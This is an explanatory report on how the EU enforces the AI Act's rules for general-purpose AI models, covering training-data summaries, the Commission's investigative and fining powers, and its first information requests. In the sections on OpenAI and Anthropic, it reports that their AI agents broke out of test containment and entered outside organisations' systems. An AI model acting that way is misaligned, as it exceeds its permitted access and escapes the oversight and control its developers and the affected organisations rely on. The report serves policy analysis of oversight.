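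For months, providers published little that could be assessed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November. Both companies published short descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models. Mistral included a section on data in its technical documentation. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the digital policy group Open Future, concluded that none of this came close to the detail the template requires.

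By 24 March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

Larger companies began publishing summaries as August approached. In *EU AI Act training transparency*, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers in mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Google had therefore published its summary months late, but before fines became possible. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the template and still described their data in ordinary prose.

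Signing the Code was a poor predictor of compliance. Meta filed a summary despite having rejected the Code, while Anthropic and Mistral had signed it in full but filed none. The summary has its own template, separate from the Code's three chapters, so the good-faith promise about Code commitments probably did not excuse a missing summary.

When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and believed 20 models still lacked one, not counting older models, which have until 2027. It graded 38 of the summaries, giving most a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty.

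The template may be partly to blame. Maynard points out that companies report the size of their training data only in broad bands, so even an honest and complete summary reveals rather little. But that doesn't excuse the companies that published nothing, and filling in a short form with such broad bands should have been one of the easier duties to meet on time.

The summaries show how companies treated a clear, public and fairly light obligation when nobody could punish them. Most of the large developers left it until the last few months, and some missed the date altogether. In a later count, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Both figures had risen, presumably in part because the researchers were tracking more models. The summaries are not a fair guide to how providers treated their other duties, because a company could neglect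 this form and still test its models carefully for dangerous abilities, or do the reverse.

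## The powers of August 2026 and their first use

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the enforcement powers it had lacked for a year. Three weeks later it used the mildest of them, the power to request information. By early December it had announced no model evaluations, compulsory measures or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

### The four powers

A case against a provider could go through four steps, each with its own article in the AI Act.

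1. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
2. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The provider must give access, which can include the source code, and the Office can appoint outside experts to do the work.
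3. Article 93 lets the Commission require changes. It can tell a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for breaking the rules, and also for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure.

The Commission can skip steps, for example by fining a provider for a missing copyright policy without testing the model. But it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so such orders depend on the AI Office's ability to test the most advanced models well.

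The powers are narrower than the Commission's powers over online platforms. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that in cases about AI models the Commission generally can't interview people, take statements or carry out inspections. It has to work from documents, written answers and tests. When enforcement began, the Commission opened a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a provider report violations confidentially, which may help to make up for these limits.

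The Commission can also use its powers to request information, evaluate a model and request measures if a simple majority of the Scientific Panel, its group of independent experts, votes to send an alert about the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Providers have the right to be heard before the Commission acts against them, except in an emergency, and they can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice.

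### What happens if a provider doesn't answer

Providers are legally obliged to supply what the Commission formally requests, but ignoring a request does not immediately lead to a fine. The Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one too risks a penalty, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company can ignore without risking a fine, though it can't give a false answer, and only a formal decision compels a reply. The AI Office seems to have borrowed the idea.

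### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

The maximum fine is the same for all companies with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

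Some news reports, including the Reuters story *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026), give a maximum fine of 7%. That ceiling applies to using AI in ways the Act bans outright, not to breaches of model providers' duties.

### The first requests

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the MEP Piotr Müller that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", Agence Europe reported. Her description of the law was accurate, but she did not indicate how readily she expected the Commission to use these powers.

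Virkkunen's statement on the start of enforcement, which the Commission announced on 30 July, was also fairly mild. She called AI "a transformative technology" with benefits for people and businesses, but also warned about the most advanced AI, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected companies to have worked out whether the rules covered them, drafted the documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

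Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview with Euractiv that week. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on three subjects:

- how they protect their models, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

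She also said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Companies that cooperated during the year before penalties applied could therefore avoid formal questions, at least in the first round.

The Commission did not publish the companies' names. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) placed them in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese firms. Accounts of who got which questions differ. Reuters reported that more than 30 companies got questions first about safety and later about copyright, whereas Euractiv, which had spoken to Virkkunen that week, linked the figure of 30 to copyright alone.

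On the last weekend of August, Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The news agency AFP quoted the post on 1 September in a story that The Star published as *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Her statement was firmer than anything she had told Parliament about AI models in 2024. The post may explain why some accounts date the requests to 29 August.

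### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during testing. Asked about this on 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that the Commission took such events very seriously and was in close contact with the companies.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report. As it had promised, the Office began with dialogue.

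Virkkunen's tone grew more confident over the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at a conference shortly before 6 October she praised the AI Act as a strong basis for dealing with the problems AI agents were causing, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

On 9 October Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. The European Commission had called it to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor advanced models, and AI that helps to improve itself. She told the experts that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject of the requests, she said, was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Euronews,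 the experts said that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety and cybersecurity practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

The same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act could deal with rogue AI systems. Some technology companies had called the rules outdated, and she replied that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. She was still assessing the companies' answers.

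In Dublin on 14 October she said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and repeated the promise to take all necessary steps. She did not name either company.

The Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked them about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The panel had contributed questions after its October meeting, so at least some of the questions must be newer than the letters of 24 August.

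Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies, while AFP called the August letters a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission has not published any replies or said whether it is satisfied with them.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether that puts the OpenAI and Anthropic cases outside the Commission's powers.

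Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a developer has put an agent into service just because the agent escaped from a test.

The law's structure gives him some support. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as placing a product on the market. Gori does not think the question is settled, but most of the duties depend on a release, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research prototypes.

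The Commission has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models with customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

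The virus comparison is the weaker argument. A developer whose model gets out by accident has not offered it to anyone, commercially or otherwise. Harm to European customers is a good reason to want the law to apply, but it doesn't make the accident a release. Gori mentions a similar problem in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether that should be a sufficient excuse, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

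The argument from the whole lifecycle has more basis in the text. The duty in Article 55 to deal with risks covers those from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The early notification duty also supports this argument, as does the refusal to exempt models with systemic risk that a company uses only in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act.

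Scannell's side can reasonably reply that Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The duty to deal with risks from development might therefore begin only on release, and then cover the earlier development too. If so, the Commission could examine how a company tested a model that it later released, but not one that it abandoned.

OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to report an earlier incident, from May, although the Act required it to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the July incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't prove that the Act required it, since OpenAI may have reported as a precaution or because of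 the reporting commitments it made when it signed the Code.

Timing is a second obstacle, because the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission would probably find it easier to penalise a misleading answer, or poor safety practices that continued after 2 August, than the incidents themselves.

The Commission can ask questions without winning this argument, because both companies already sell advanced models in the EU, and how they contain models during tests is relevant to whether they manage risk properly. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine one of the companies or restrict an unreleased model. The Court of Justice would then have to decide.

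### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In September a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The EU's reasoning, according to the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026), was that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans.

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees about the legal powers. He told Soares that the Office can get access to models, run its own evaluations and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous ones. But he says the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, reported in early October that the Commission faced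 criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The critics included an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

The staffing figures lend the critics some support. In June, Virkkunen said about 40 people were working on AI safety. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 in the unit that would use the new powers. On either count, a few dozen officials have to follow all the most advanced models from the United States, China and Europe, and assess their developers' answers.

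Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Commission was also recruiting more staff when enforcement began and had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing and evaluating models. The Scientific Panel adds expertise the Office would struggle to hire, but its members have other jobs, mostly in universities. In late November they were still scoping their first projects on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

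More staff would not solve every problem. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab, which graded the training summaries, told Soares that if the Commission restricts a model, the company can say it has fixed the fault or switched models. Pandit thinks regulators should concentrate on preventing the next incident and spell out what they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer solves a safety problem.

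The Commission would probably need an evaluation of the model before it could impose a condition like that. Sending questions and reading the answers is the easiest part of the job for a small office. Testing a frontier model takes far more technical skill, which the AI Office has yet to demonstrate in a formal case.
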